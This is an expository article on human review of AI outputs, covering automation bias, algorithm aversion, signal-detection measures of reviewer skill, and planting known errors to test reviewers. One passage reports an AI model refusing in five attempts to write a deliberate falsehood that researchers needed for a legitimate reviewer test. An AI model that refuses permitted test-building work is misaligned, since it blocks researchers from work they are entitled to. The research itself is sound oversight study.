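# Individual differences in trust, over-reliance and aversion toward AI, and what they mean for human review

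## Trust, reliance and the two ways reviewers go wrong

In human review of AI outputs, a reviewer checks what an AI system has produced before anyone acts on it, and may accept, correct or reject it. Doctors check diagnostic software this way, and loan officers check credit scores. Some reviewers accept almost everything the system produces, while others often overrule it. Psychologists and engineers were studying both habits long before the current generation of AI.

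Pathologists sometimes estimate what share of the cells on a tissue slide are tumour cells. Suppose the true share on a slide is 30%. A pathologist estimates 30%, sees that the AI system gives 50%, and changes the answer to 50%. On the next slide, the system gives the right figure, but a second pathologist sticks to their own estimate, which is well off. The first reviewer has accepted an AI error, and the second has rejected a correct answer.

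These two slides are invented, but the task comes from an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes the experiment, in which 28 trained pathology experts made 560 estimates with AI help. In 67 of them, the experts replaced their own earlier estimate with a conflicting one from the AI. Of those switches, 29 improved the answer and 38 replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one. The 38 are about 7% of all 560 estimates, but that figure understates the problem because the total includes estimates on which the AI was right and the experts had no error to catch.

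Many rules for the oversight of AI assume that a person who checks the AI's work will distrust it when they should. If that is false, or true only of some people, human review is less effective than those rules assume. Testing the assumption requires separating "trust" from "reliance", because the two words are often used interchangeably but mean different things.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will serve one's goals when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. Lee and See distinguished the two in *Trust in Automation* (2004) because earlier writers had used "trust" for beliefs, attitudes, intentions and actions. In their account, beliefs about a system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour only if circumstances allow. A reviewer who distrusts a system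 may still accept its output because forty more cases are waiting, and one who trusts it may still overrule it because they are confident in their own judgement.

Reliance can turn out in four ways:

| | The AI output is right | The AI output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts it | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| Reviewer rejects it | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Appropriate reliance means accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones, and most of the difficulty is in doing this case by case. Lee and See use three terms for how well trust fits a system. Calibration is the match between the level of trust and the system's real capability. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability; when it is poor, a large change in capability changes trust only a little. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to particular functions and moments rather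 than to the system as a whole. A reviewer with perfect calibration but no specificity knows that the system is right nine times in ten but can't tell whether it is right in the current case.

### Three layers of trust

Reviewers arrive with some trust in automation and develop the rest on the job. Hoff and Bashir's review, *Trust in Automation* (2015), organised 127 experiments from 101 papers into a model with three layers of trust. Dispositional trust is a person's enduring tendency to trust automation. Zhang's summary of the model links it to culture, age, gender and personality. Situational trust varies with the task, the setting and the person's current state. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about such systems and from experience with the one in use.

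Most differences between reviewers fit this scheme. Propensity to trust (a general readiness to trust machines before using a particular one) and need for cognition (how much someone seeks out and enjoys effortful thinking) are dispositional. Expertise is situational rather than fixed, since a radiologist who is an expert on mammograms is a novice on loan applications. Confidence about the case at hand and tiredness at the end of a shift are also situational. AI literacy (knowledge of how AI systems work and fail) and the memory of having seen this system make a mistake are learned.

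The layers of trust differ in how much an employer can change them. Training can change learned trust, and altering the task can change situational trust, but an employer can do little about disposition except select for it. Disposition may also matter less over time. Research on trust between people, which Lee and See summarise, found that it matters most when a situation is ambiguous and less as a relationship develops. One gap in such models is the field of use. Pak (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, treats it as an open question how far trust depends on whether the technology serves, say, transport or medicine.

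### From ignored formulas to automation bias

Research on the two failures began from opposite observations. Researchers who studied expert judgement saw people ignoring formulas that could outperform them. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared human and statistical forecasts of outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations, and the statistical forecasts did better. A later meta-analysis of 136 studies, cited in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), found that algorithms had an average advantage of 10%. The experts did not believe Meehl. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports that anecdotes about their reaction became received wisdom. Decades passed before anyone tested the supposed mistrust by experiment.

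In cockpits, by contrast, the problem was too much reliance on automation. In 1992, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues gave pilots a simulated engine fire and an automated checklist that wrongly recommended shutting down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of the pilots shut it down, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named both failures, using "misuse" for relying on automation too much and "disuse" for neglecting or rejecting it. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground, while operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley also warned that large differences between individuals make it hard to predict who will use automation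 and when.

Automation bias, a narrower idea than misuse, is the tendency to follow an automated cue instead of checking for oneself. In *Automation bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues describe people using the cue as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This leads to two types of error. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the system raised no alert, as when a radiologist misses a tumour because the software marked nothing on the scan. In an error of commission, the person follows an output that is wrong.

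Skitka measured both in *Automation*, a report to NASA on work with Mosier. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights, keeping a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid stayed silent on six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without one. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions.

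The aided group still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for the unaided group. But students in the aided group varied very widely, even though they all had the same training and the same warning. Of the 39, one followed none of the six wrong instructions and nine followed all of them.

### Weak and strong automation bias

A person who makes an error of commission may never have looked at the gauges, or may have looked and followed the aid anyway. Skitka tried to separate the two explanations with a pencil-and-paper version of the engine problem. Seventy students read that a computer indicated a problem in one engine and the gauges indicated a problem in the other. They were told how reliable each source was and made 18 choices. They showed no overall preference for the computer and mostly went with whichever source was more reliable.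 Skitka concluded that people in the flight simulator had failed to check the gauges, rather than weighing and dismissing them.

That conclusion holds only for the average student. The scores had two peaks, one for people who leaned towards the gauges and one for people who leaned towards the computer. In a parallel study about a car's warning system, most people scored near the middle, so the leaning may depend as much on the situation as on the person.

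Later experiments found that people accept wrong advice from automated aids mainly, but not only, because they fail to check it. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes earlier studies in which 21% to 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis from an aid. Most of those people had not verified it properly, and few who had checked everything made the mistake. The paper's own results pointed to three causes: incomplete cross-checking, actively discounting contrary information, and a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect in which people open the relevant display but don't take in what it shows.

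Jovchevski and colleagues reduce this to two forms. In weak automation bias, the reviewer follows the system without consulting available contrary evidence. In strong automation bias, the reviewer knows of the contrary evidence and follows the system anyway. Looking without seeing doesn't fit clearly into either form. Their example of the weak form is a simulated prescribing system used by 120 final-year medical students. When its advice was wrong, errors of omission rose by 33.3% and errors of commission by 65.8% in the simpler scenarios, compared with having no advice, partly because the students looked up less of the information that would have exposed the mistake. Their example of the strong form is the 38 pathology estimates.

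The pathology experiment leaves open whether the strong form exists, because it did not control for confidence. A pathologist who is unsure of an estimate and has seen the AI do well may be rational to defer. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that confidence is irrelevant to calibration, which depends on whether reliance tracks the system's actual performance. That test is too strict for single cases, because it would count any reasonable deference that happened to turn out badly as bias. Their argument is stronger for a loan officer who knows that a scoring system's data under-represent gig workers and defers to it about a gig worker anyway.

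Better evidence comes from a trust game that Klingbeil and colleagues published in 2024. Players judged from a partner's record whether that partner would cooperate, and some players then received advice. Among players who thought cooperation very unlikely, 6% of the control group cooperated, compared with 44% of those who received AI advice to cooperate. Advice labeled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect.

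The two forms call for different remedies. A change in procedure can get a reviewer to open the patient's record, but it will not help a reviewer who has read the record and still defers to the system. Alberdi (2009) objected to the word "over-reliance" because it invites a standard response of more training or new procedures, which do not address every cause. Reviewers can also wrongly accept a system's output without any automation bias. A reviewer who cannot practically obtain contrary evidence, or whose workload rules out checking, will over-rely on the system whatever their habits of mind.

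### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject or avoid algorithmic advice even when it is better than the alternative. Dietvorst and colleagues named it and found one cause. In five studies with 2,367 participants, people forecast either the success of business students or the rank of US states by air passengers. They then chose whether a statistical model or a human, usually themselves, would make the forecasts that determined their bonus. Before choosing, some had seen how the model's forecasts turned out, some the human's, some both and some neither.

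The model forecast more accurately than the humans in every study. Its forecasts of student success correlated with the real outcomes at 0.53, against 0.16 for the humans. Yet in all four studies that varied whether people saw the model perform, those who had seen it were less likely to bet on it. People who saw both forecasters at work were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them had watched it outperform the human. Seeing the model err lowered confidence in it in all four studies, while seeing the human err, usually by more, lowered confidence in the human in only one.

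Four years later Logg and colleagues reported what looks like the opposite. Their participants made an estimate, received advice and then estimated again, and the measure was how far they moved:

weight on advice = (second estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it outright. In the first of six experiments, 202 people guessed the weight of a person in a photograph, and everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds. On average, those who thought the advice came from an algorithm gave it a weight of 0.45, and those who thought it came from other people gave it 0.30. Logg and colleagues call this effect algorithm appreciation. When they asked researchers in the field to predict the outcome of one experiment, the researchers predicted aversion.

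The two sets of results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that the people in Dietvorst's control groups, who had seen no forecasts, chose the model more often than the human. Aversion appeared among participants who had seen the model err. Appreciation also weakened when the alternative to the algorithm was the participant's own estimate instead of another adviser's. Both conditions apply to working reviewers, who remember a growing number of AI errors and have their own opinion on each case. This gives some reason to expect aversion in review work, but the evidence is limited because Dietvorst's participants made one choice that covered all future forecasts, which is closer to deciding whether to buy a system than to checking its outputs one at a time. Recent meta-analyses give a better idea of which tendency prevails in which settings.

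### Why bias and aversion are not two ends of one scale

The same reviewer can accept some wrong AI outputs and reject some correct ones, so it is misleading to place reviewers on a line from automation bias to algorithm aversion, with the good reviewer in the middle. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, comes close to this picture when it describes over-reliance and under-reliance as opposite forms of miscalibrated trust. That description is correct for a single output, since nobody can both accept and reject it.

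Suppose two reviewers each check the same 100 outputs, of which 90 are right, and each accepts 90. The first chooses at random, and so on average passes nine of the ten errors and rejects nine right answers. The second passes only one error and rejects only one right answer. The reviewers are equally trusting, and their acceptance rate matches the system's accuracy, but they differ in sensitivity, which is how well a reviewer tells wrong outputs from right ones. The difference is not in their criterion, which is how much suspicion a reviewer needs before flagging an output.

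People in experiments show this mixture. Skitka's students underrated their aid, believing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%, yet they followed about two thirds of its wrong instructions. In the photograph experiment, people preferred the algorithm's advice to advice from other humans but still under-used it, moving their estimates less than halfway towards a figure that was one pound from the truth.

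Lee and See cite an unexpected result from Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993), who grouped people by their scores on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, the high scorers, who were readiest to trust machines, caught 53.4% of its failures, while the low scorers caught 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do, as some studies of trust between people also found. They say this needs more research, and one experiment is limited evidence, but the result gives some reason to doubt that hiring sceptics would reduce over-reliance.

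## Measuring how well a reviewer tells right AI outputs from wrong ones

In the complacency experiment by Singh and colleagues, the people most inclined to trust machines caught more of the automation's failures. We can't tell why from the detection rate alone. They may have been better at distinguishing failures from normal operation, or they may have raised the alarm more often whether or not anything had failed. To find out, we also need to count how often a reviewer flags something that is right, which many common measures leave out.

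### What agreement and accuracy hide

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of AI outputs that the reviewer accepts. Suppose an AI system produces 200 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. Reviewer A flags 12 of the wrong outputs and 18 of the right ones and accepts the other 170, so the agreement rate is 85%. A reviewer who flagged 30 outputs at random would have the same rate.

Overall accuracy can mislead even more. Reviewer A makes the correct decision on 174 of the 200 outputs, or 87%, while someone who accepts everything unread is correct on 180, or 90%. When errors are rare, accuracy favours the reviewer who accepts everything, unless a missed error is weighted more heavily than a false flag. Accuracy is still the most common measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure appropriate reliance. Of these,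 16 reported accuracy, 13 reported over-reliance, and only 8 reported under-reliance.

| Measure | Calculation | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Outputs accepted ÷ outputs reviewed | Whether the accepted outputs were right |
| Switch rate | Changes to the AI's answer ÷ cases where the reviewer's first answer differed from it | Whether the change helped |
| Weight of advice | Distance moved towards the advice ÷ distance between first estimate and advice | Whether the advice was good |
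| Over-reliance rate | Wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs | Right outputs rejected |
| Under-reliance rate | Right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs | Wrong outputs accepted |
| Relative AI reliance | Changes to the AI's answer ÷ cases where the reviewer was first wrong and the AI right | Giving way to a wrong AI |
| Relative self-reliance | First answers kept ÷ cases where the reviewer was first right and the AI wrong | Resisting a right AI |

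Weight of advice, which Logg and colleagues used, suits numerical estimates. An average weight of 0.5 can come from someone who always moves halfway to the advice, or from someone who fully adopts half the advice and ignores the rest. A good reviewer would have a weight near 1 on good advice and near 0 on bad advice, so good and bad advice need separate averages. Trust questionnaires record attitudes and don't measure any of these behaviours.

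The over-reliance and under-reliance rates are informative only together, because a reviewer can get an over-reliance rate of zero by flagging everything. Papers also use the same name for different fractions, so readers have to check the denominator. Raees and Papangelis, for instance, define over-reliance as the number of harmful switches divided by the number of cases in which the reviewer and the AI first disagreed, whether or not the AI was wrong.

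### Using the reviewer's own first answer

A reviewer who accepts a right output may have judged it well or may already have held the same opinion. Schemmer and colleagues introduced the last two measures in the table in 2023 to address this. The reviewer answers before seeing the AI's answer, then sees it and may change their own. The measures count only cases where either the reviewer's first answer or the AI's answer was right, but not both.

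Suppose a reviewer's initial answer differs from an AI system's in 30 cases. The AI is right in 20 of them, and the reviewer switches to its answer in 15 of those. The reviewer is right in the other ten but switches in six. Relative AI reliance is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75, and relative self-reliance is 4 ÷ 10, or 0.40. The reviewer switches 75% of the time when switching helps and 60% of the time when it does harm, which is weak discrimination. The overall switch rate, 21 ÷ 30 or 70%, doesn't separate the two. Under Raees and Papangelis's definition, the over-reliance rate would be 6 ÷ 30, or 20%, even though the reviewer switches in 60% of the cases where the AI is wrong.

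Such data can easily mislead. In the pathology experiment described earlier, the pathologists made 29 helpful and 38 harmful switches, but calculating the rate of each also requires knowing how often they saw a conflicting AI estimate and kept their own.

The paired measures leave out cases where the reviewer and the AI make the same mistake. They also require the reviewer to answer before seeing the AI's output. Twenty of the 22 experiments collected this first answer, but a reviewer who sees the output from the start can't give one, and answering every case first means doing much of the work twice. Text is harder to score because, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, a language model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. For factual text, one solution is to count statements instead of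 documents and record which statements the reviewer flags.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory requires only the reviewer's flags as data. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed it as a framework for human oversight. The theory assumes that each output arouses some suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong outputs arouse more on average, but some right outputs arouse more than some wrong ones, so no threshold of suspicion separates the two groups perfectly.

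In the standard version, suspicion follows a normal distribution for right outputs and another for wrong outputs, with the same spread. Take that spread as the unit, and put the mean for right outputs at 0 and the mean for wrong outputs at d′. The reviewer flags any output whose suspicion exceeds a threshold k. The hit rate H is the share of wrong outputs flagged, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of right outputs flagged. Let z(p) be the point below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

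z(H) = d′ − k

z(F) = −k

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the threshold and leaves sensitivity:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The criterion c is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the two means, k − d′/2. Substituting for k and d′ gives

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A reviewer with a d′ of 0 flags right and wrong outputs at the same rate. A high c means that the reviewer flags only outputs that look very suspicious, and a negative c means that the reviewer is sceptical and flags outputs readily. The over-reliance rate described earlier equals 1 − H, and the under-reliance rate equals F. Some papers reverse the sign of c. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models how people accept advice instead of how they flag errors, so a negative c there means that the person tends to accept advice.

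The formulas fail when a reviewer catches every error or none, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard correction that adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. Twenty hits out of 20 become 20.5 out of 21, which gives a z(H) of about 1.98.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI recommendations shifted c, a change that comparing accuracy alone would have missed. The experiment asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked alone, some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore evidence without a recommendation. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups, but c was 0.19 to 0.34 lower in the three groups that received recommendations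 than in the group working alone. A "hit" here was finding a theme, so the lower c means that people needed less evidence to say a theme was present, not that they were more suspicious of the AI.

### Which of two reviewers is better

Reviewer B checks the same 200 outputs as A, flagging 16 of the 20 wrong ones and 54 of the 180 right ones.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 12 ÷ 20 = 60% | 16 ÷ 20 = 80% |
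| False-alarm rate | 18 ÷ 180 = 10% | 54 ÷ 180 = 30% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.53 | 1.37 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.51 | −0.16 |
| Cost if a miss costs 10 and a false flag 1 | 98 | 94 |
| Cost if a miss costs 5 and a false flag 1 | 58 | 74 |

B catches more errors than A because B is more sceptical, but B is slightly worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones. A misses eight errors and B misses four, but B raises 36 more false flags, so B is the better reviewer only if a miss is more than nine times as bad as a false flag. A test that scored only the errors caught would rank B higher regardless of the stakes.

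Peh and colleagues also give the threshold that produces the lowest expected cost. If correct decisions cost nothing, the reviewer does best to flag an output when its level of suspicion is at least β times as likely for a wrong output as for a right one, where

β = (right outputs ÷ wrong outputs) × (cost of a false flag ÷ cost of a miss)

In the standard model, the best c is (ln β)/d′. With 180 right outputs, 20 wrong ones and a miss costing 10, β is 0.9, and the best c for A is about −0.07. A's criterion of 0.51 is much too high for those stakes. If A moved to the best criterion by flagging more of the doubtful outputs, the expected cost would fall from 98 to about 84, well below B's 94. B's cost is already close to the lowest that B's sensitivity allows. An employer who compared only the current costs would choose B, although instructing A to flag more outputs might have worked better.

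Peh and colleagues describe over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes. But a reviewer whose criterion is well placed will also pass many errors if their sensitivity is poor. Telling such a reviewer to be more suspicious mostly leads them to flag more correct outputs.

### Two reasons for caution about d′

The gap between A's d′ and B's is 0.17 before rounding, based on 20 wrong outputs. Its standard error is about 0.46 by the usual approximation, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

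The assumption of equal spread matters as well. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, tested it with professional airport screeners. In the first experiment, 31 screeners examined 128 X-ray images, half of which contained a prohibited item. They worked once in their normal way and once under an instruction to flag more readily. The instruction should have changed only c, but d′ fell too. A related measure stayed constant:

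dₐ = √(2 ÷ (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

Here s is the spread for harmless bags divided by the spread for bags with a threat. The measure was constant when s was 0.6, and a second experiment, with 124 screeners, gave an s of 0.5. One likely reason s is below 1 is that some threats are obvious and others are hard to see, which widens the distribution for bags with a threat.

AI errors probably vary in the same way, since a false date is easier to catch than a missing caveat. With s at 0.6, A scores 1.24 and B scores 1.40, so the ranking reverses. A is ahead only if s is above about 0.78. With s at 0.6, moving A's criterion would also barely lower A's cost, because the lowest A could reach is about 96. Sterchi and colleagues recommend reporting dₐ with s at 0.5 alongside d′. It is better to estimate s by asking reviewers how confident they are in each decision. Each confidence level then acts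 as a separate threshold, and the resulting pairs of hit and false-alarm rates show how the two rates change together.

### Planting errors in the work

All these measures require knowing which outputs were wrong, which nobody knows in live work. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, by Langer, Lazar and Baum, describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may not work, and empirical tests, which take many resources. Planted errors, which are known mistakes put among the outputs, let an employer test review during normal work.

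Airports have the longest record with this method. Software inserts stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives into the images of passengers' bags, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the image was planted. If it was, the screener examines the bag again with the planted image removed. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, airports use the system to measure performance, to show screeners threats more often, and to give them feedback they would otherwise rarely get.

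Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, tested whether airport screeners' hit rates on planted threats predict how well they detect real prohibited items. They compared results from 1.2 million planted threats, shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years, with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which auditors tried to carry real prohibited items through security. A screener whose hit rate on planted threats was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. Screeners caught 79% of the items in covert tests and a larger share of the planted threats, so scores on planted errors are better for comparing reviewers than for estimating how many real errors they miss.

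The airport's system kept no usable record of false alarms, and the covert tests counted only hits. A screener who flags many bags would do well on both measures, so the link between them may partly reflect a tendency to flag bags rather than skill at spotting threats. Anyone who plants errors in AI outputs can avoid this problem by also recording how often reviewers flag outputs known to be right.

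There is less evidence from AI outputs. Laboratory studies of automation bias do plant errors, as Skitka did with six wrong instructions from the flight aid. Six errors are enough to compare groups but too few to judge one person, because someone who follows four of the six could have a true rate of following wrong instructions anywhere from about 30% to 90%. Peh and colleagues are building a commercial test in which candidates check an AI's draft for planted errors, but so far they have tried it only on simulated candidates.

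### Making planted errors resemble real ones

A planted error works only if the reviewer cannot recognise it as planted. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which screeners thought about a third of the projected images looked unrealistic. The best models for planted errors are mistakes the system has already made. Where few are on record, published studies of errors can help. Peh and colleagues chose two types of error that such studies find common in machine-written summaries: adding content that is not in the source, and leaving out important content.

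They also tried instructing the AI model to state a falsehood. It refused in all five attempts and sometimes explained why, which would have revealed the test to the candidate. They now use code to insert errors after the model has written its draft. They also add statements that are surprising but true, so that a candidate who flags anything odd loses marks. When they gave the model a draft and its source, it corrected every planted error in all 15 runs. A candidate could therefore pass such a test by pasting the material into another AI model. This result also suggests that the most useful planted errors are those an automatic check would miss, because the others may not need a human reviewer.

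Variety matters because people learn what to look for. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search displays of letters for a rare target, and planted extra displays that contained one. In an experiment with two possible targets, a T and an O, the planted displays raised detection only for targets that appeared in them. Eye tracking showed that the students looked at no more items per display than before, but looked earlier at items resembling the target they had met most often, which may explain the result.

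Becker and colleagues leave open whether the effect carries over from letters on a screen to a medical summary or a loan file, which are far more complex. If it does, a reviewer who repeatedly sees planted false figures will get better at spotting false figures but not omissions, so the reviewer's score will rise while most of the risk remains. A planted set therefore needs to cover each kind of error that would do serious harm, with separate results for each kind.

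### How many planted errors are enough

If a reviewer misses six of 20 planted errors, the miss rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 52%, so the reviewer might be good or might be missing half the errors. With 30 misses in 100, the interval narrows to about 22% to 40%. A perfect score on a small test is also weak evidence, since someone who misses none of 20 could still have a true miss rate of up to 14%.

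Ranking reviewers against one another takes a test with many planted errors. A score's reliability is the share of the variation between people that comes from real differences instead of chance. Buser and colleagues found that a reliability of 0.7 took an average of 125 planted threats per security screener, 0.8 took 214 and 0.9 took 481. They consider 0.7 enough for a first indication or for comparing groups, and recommend at least 0.8 where a score has consequences for the person. By the formula they used, a test with 20 planted errors would have a reliability of only about 0.27, so nearly three quarters of the variation in scores would come from chance. The figures for AI review will differ, because they depend on how much the reviewers differ and how hard the errors are.

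Collecting that many takes time. At the airport, planted threats appeared in 2.9% of bags. At that rate, 100 planted errors require about 3,450 outputs, which is 69 working days for someone who reviews 50 a day. A small team may have to pool its reviewers' results, which can show whether the review as a whole works but not which reviewers are weak.

The employer also needs an estimate of the AI system's error rate, since the best criterion depends on it. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates how low that rate must be to stop checking altogether. Suppose it takes five minutes on average to find an error in a draft that has one, ten minutes to repair it and 600 minutes to deal with one that the reviewer misses. In Lijo's model, checking then takes more time than it saves when fewer than 0.85% of drafts contain an error. To show with 95% confidence that a system's error rate is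 below that threshold, someone would have to audit 352 drafts and find no errors.

### Why rare errors get through

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* summarises experiments that compared searches in which about 2% of the displays contained a target with searches in which 50% did. At the lower rate, people also raised fewer false alarms and were quicker to answer that nothing was there. A fall in both hits and false alarms indicates a higher criterion. *XRIndex*, a paper on a screening test for baggage inspectors, also attributes the effect of rarity to a change in criterion (c) and not in sensitivity (d′), though Becker and colleagues note that some studies have found changes in sensitivity as well.

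Part of this effect is rational. Suppose a reviewer has A's sensitivity, a miss is ten times as bad as a false flag, and the reviewer uses the criterion that minimizes expected harm. If 10% of outputs are wrong, the reviewer catches about 80% of the errors. If 1% are wrong, β rises from 0.9 to 9.9, and the reviewer catches only about 23%. As an AI system improves, even sensible reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of the errors that remain. Keeping detection high then requires better sensitivity, or a reason to treat each miss as worse.

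A single test in which a quarter of the outputs are wrong will therefore overstate what the same reviewer catches on an ordinary day. Regularly planting a few errors in the reviewer's normal work avoids this, because the reviewer meets real and planted errors together. It may also help the reviewer catch more real errors. In the last experiment by Becker and colleagues, students found 70.5% of one rare target without planted displays and 78.9% with them. If the employer later stops planting errors, the last measured score will probably overstate what the reviewer catches from then on.

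### Spotting drift over months

Reviewers' scores can change even when the quality of their reviewing has not. At the airport, the average hit rate rose over the four years and passed 90%. The screeners may have improved, or they may have learned to recognize the planted images, at least 10% of which the airport replaced each year. Buser and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. Differences between screeners also became harder to measure as most of them approached the top of the scale. Reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 93 planted threats in the first half-year and 189 in the eighth. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

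A simple check for familiarity is to compare reviewers' results on new and old planted errors in the same month. If they improve only on the old ones, they are remembering them. Plotting d′ and c separately also helps, because a falling hit rate with a steady false-alarm rate suggests that reviewers have become worse at telling right from wrong, while a fall in both rates suggests that they have become less suspicious. With 100 planted errors in each period, even a drop in the miss rate from 30% to 20% could be chance.

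The AI system's mistakes can change too. Peh and colleagues found that adding six facts to one task's materials cut the rate of a typical model mistake from nine runs in ten to four in ten, though the human's job stayed the same. After a model update or a change in inputs, old planted errors may no longer resemble the ones the system makes.

### What to tell reviewers

The airport screeners knew the system was monitoring them, and their scores still predicted their results on the covert tests. An employer can tell reviewers that some outputs contain planted errors, roughly how many, and how it uses the results, without revealing which outputs they are. Reviewers also need to know that false flags count against them, because otherwise the easiest way to get a good score is to flag everything.

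Immediate feedback is worth giving. Planted targets helped the students in Becker's experiment even without feedback, but students who received it found 75% of the rare targets overall, compared with 68% for those who did not. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who learns from feedback that a bag contains no planted threat may assume it contains no threat at all. After revealing a planted error, the system should restore the original output and send it back for a fresh review, since it may also contain a real error. Before anyone uses an output, the system must also remove any planted error the reviewer missed.

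Reviewers need accurate information about the AI's error rate. Lijo planted wrong figures in short financial briefs, each with nine figures to check, and had an AI model review them. The model was told different error rates. When told the true rate, it let no wrong figures through. When told a rate ten times too low, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures and passed an error in 22.5% of the briefs. The size of the effect may not carry over to people, because the reviewer was a model with explicit costs in its instructions. But the same risk could arise in a workplace where the only figure reviewers hear is the vendor's claim about accuracy.

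## Working out whether reviewers will accept too much or too little

Planted errors show which mistakes reviewers make once a review is running. The designer has to guess before then, because reviewers who accept too much need a reason to slow down, while those who reject too much need a reason to use the system at all. The research seems to support either guess. Studies of whether people would rather deal with an AI or a human mostly find a mild dislike of AI, but when people are given wrong AI outputs in experiments, they mostly accept too many of them.

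### What the studies of aversion measured

Three meta-analyses from 2025 pooled experiments comparing how people respond to AI and to humans. They report results as Cohen's d, the difference between the two average responses divided by the standard deviation of the responses. A negative d means people favoured the human. At a d of −0.50, about 69% of people responding to a human are more favourable than the average person responding to an AI, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

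The meta-analysis *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combined 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI when it seemed more capable than humans and the task didn't seem to need personal treatment (d = 0.27). Otherwise they preferred humans (d = −0.50). According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to favour AI for tasks such as fraud detection but resist it for tasks such as therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis. Jackson Lu, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, attributes this resistance to people's wish to be seen as unique and to have a doctor or recruiter who can understand their particular situation.

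Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, found a smaller average aversion (−0.21) across 440 effect sizes and 76,142 participants. Responses were more negative in transport and public safety than in business and management. Aversion was weaker in more realistic studies, and it shrank over the two decades of research they covered, approaching zero in the most recent years.

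Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, put the average at −0.15, from 287 effect sizes and 119,358 people. They also estimated how much each feature of the AI and the task moved acceptance when the others stayed the same:

| Feature | Change in d |
|---|---|
| People see the AI as more capable than humans | +0.48 |
| Participants earn extra for doing well | +0.36 |
| The AI acts by itself instead of advising | −0.34 |
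| The AI looks or talks like a human | −0.38 |
| The task involves sensitive personal data | −0.23 |
| The task involves a moral judgement | −0.20 |

A low error rate made no significant difference, which suggests that reviewers may not adjust to a system's record unprompted. The averages are also a poor guide to what will happen in any one workplace. The middle half of the effects that Li and colleagues collected ran from −0.43 to 0.26, so at least a quarter of them favoured AI.

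### Why people who prefer humans still pass AI errors

The meta-analyses don't support the obvious explanation that people say they dislike AI but use it anyway. Li and colleagues found about as much aversion in what people did (−0.17) as in what they said (−0.12), and more in what they did after adjusting for other features. Qin and colleagues likewise found that any preference for AI was stronger in attitudes than in behaviour.

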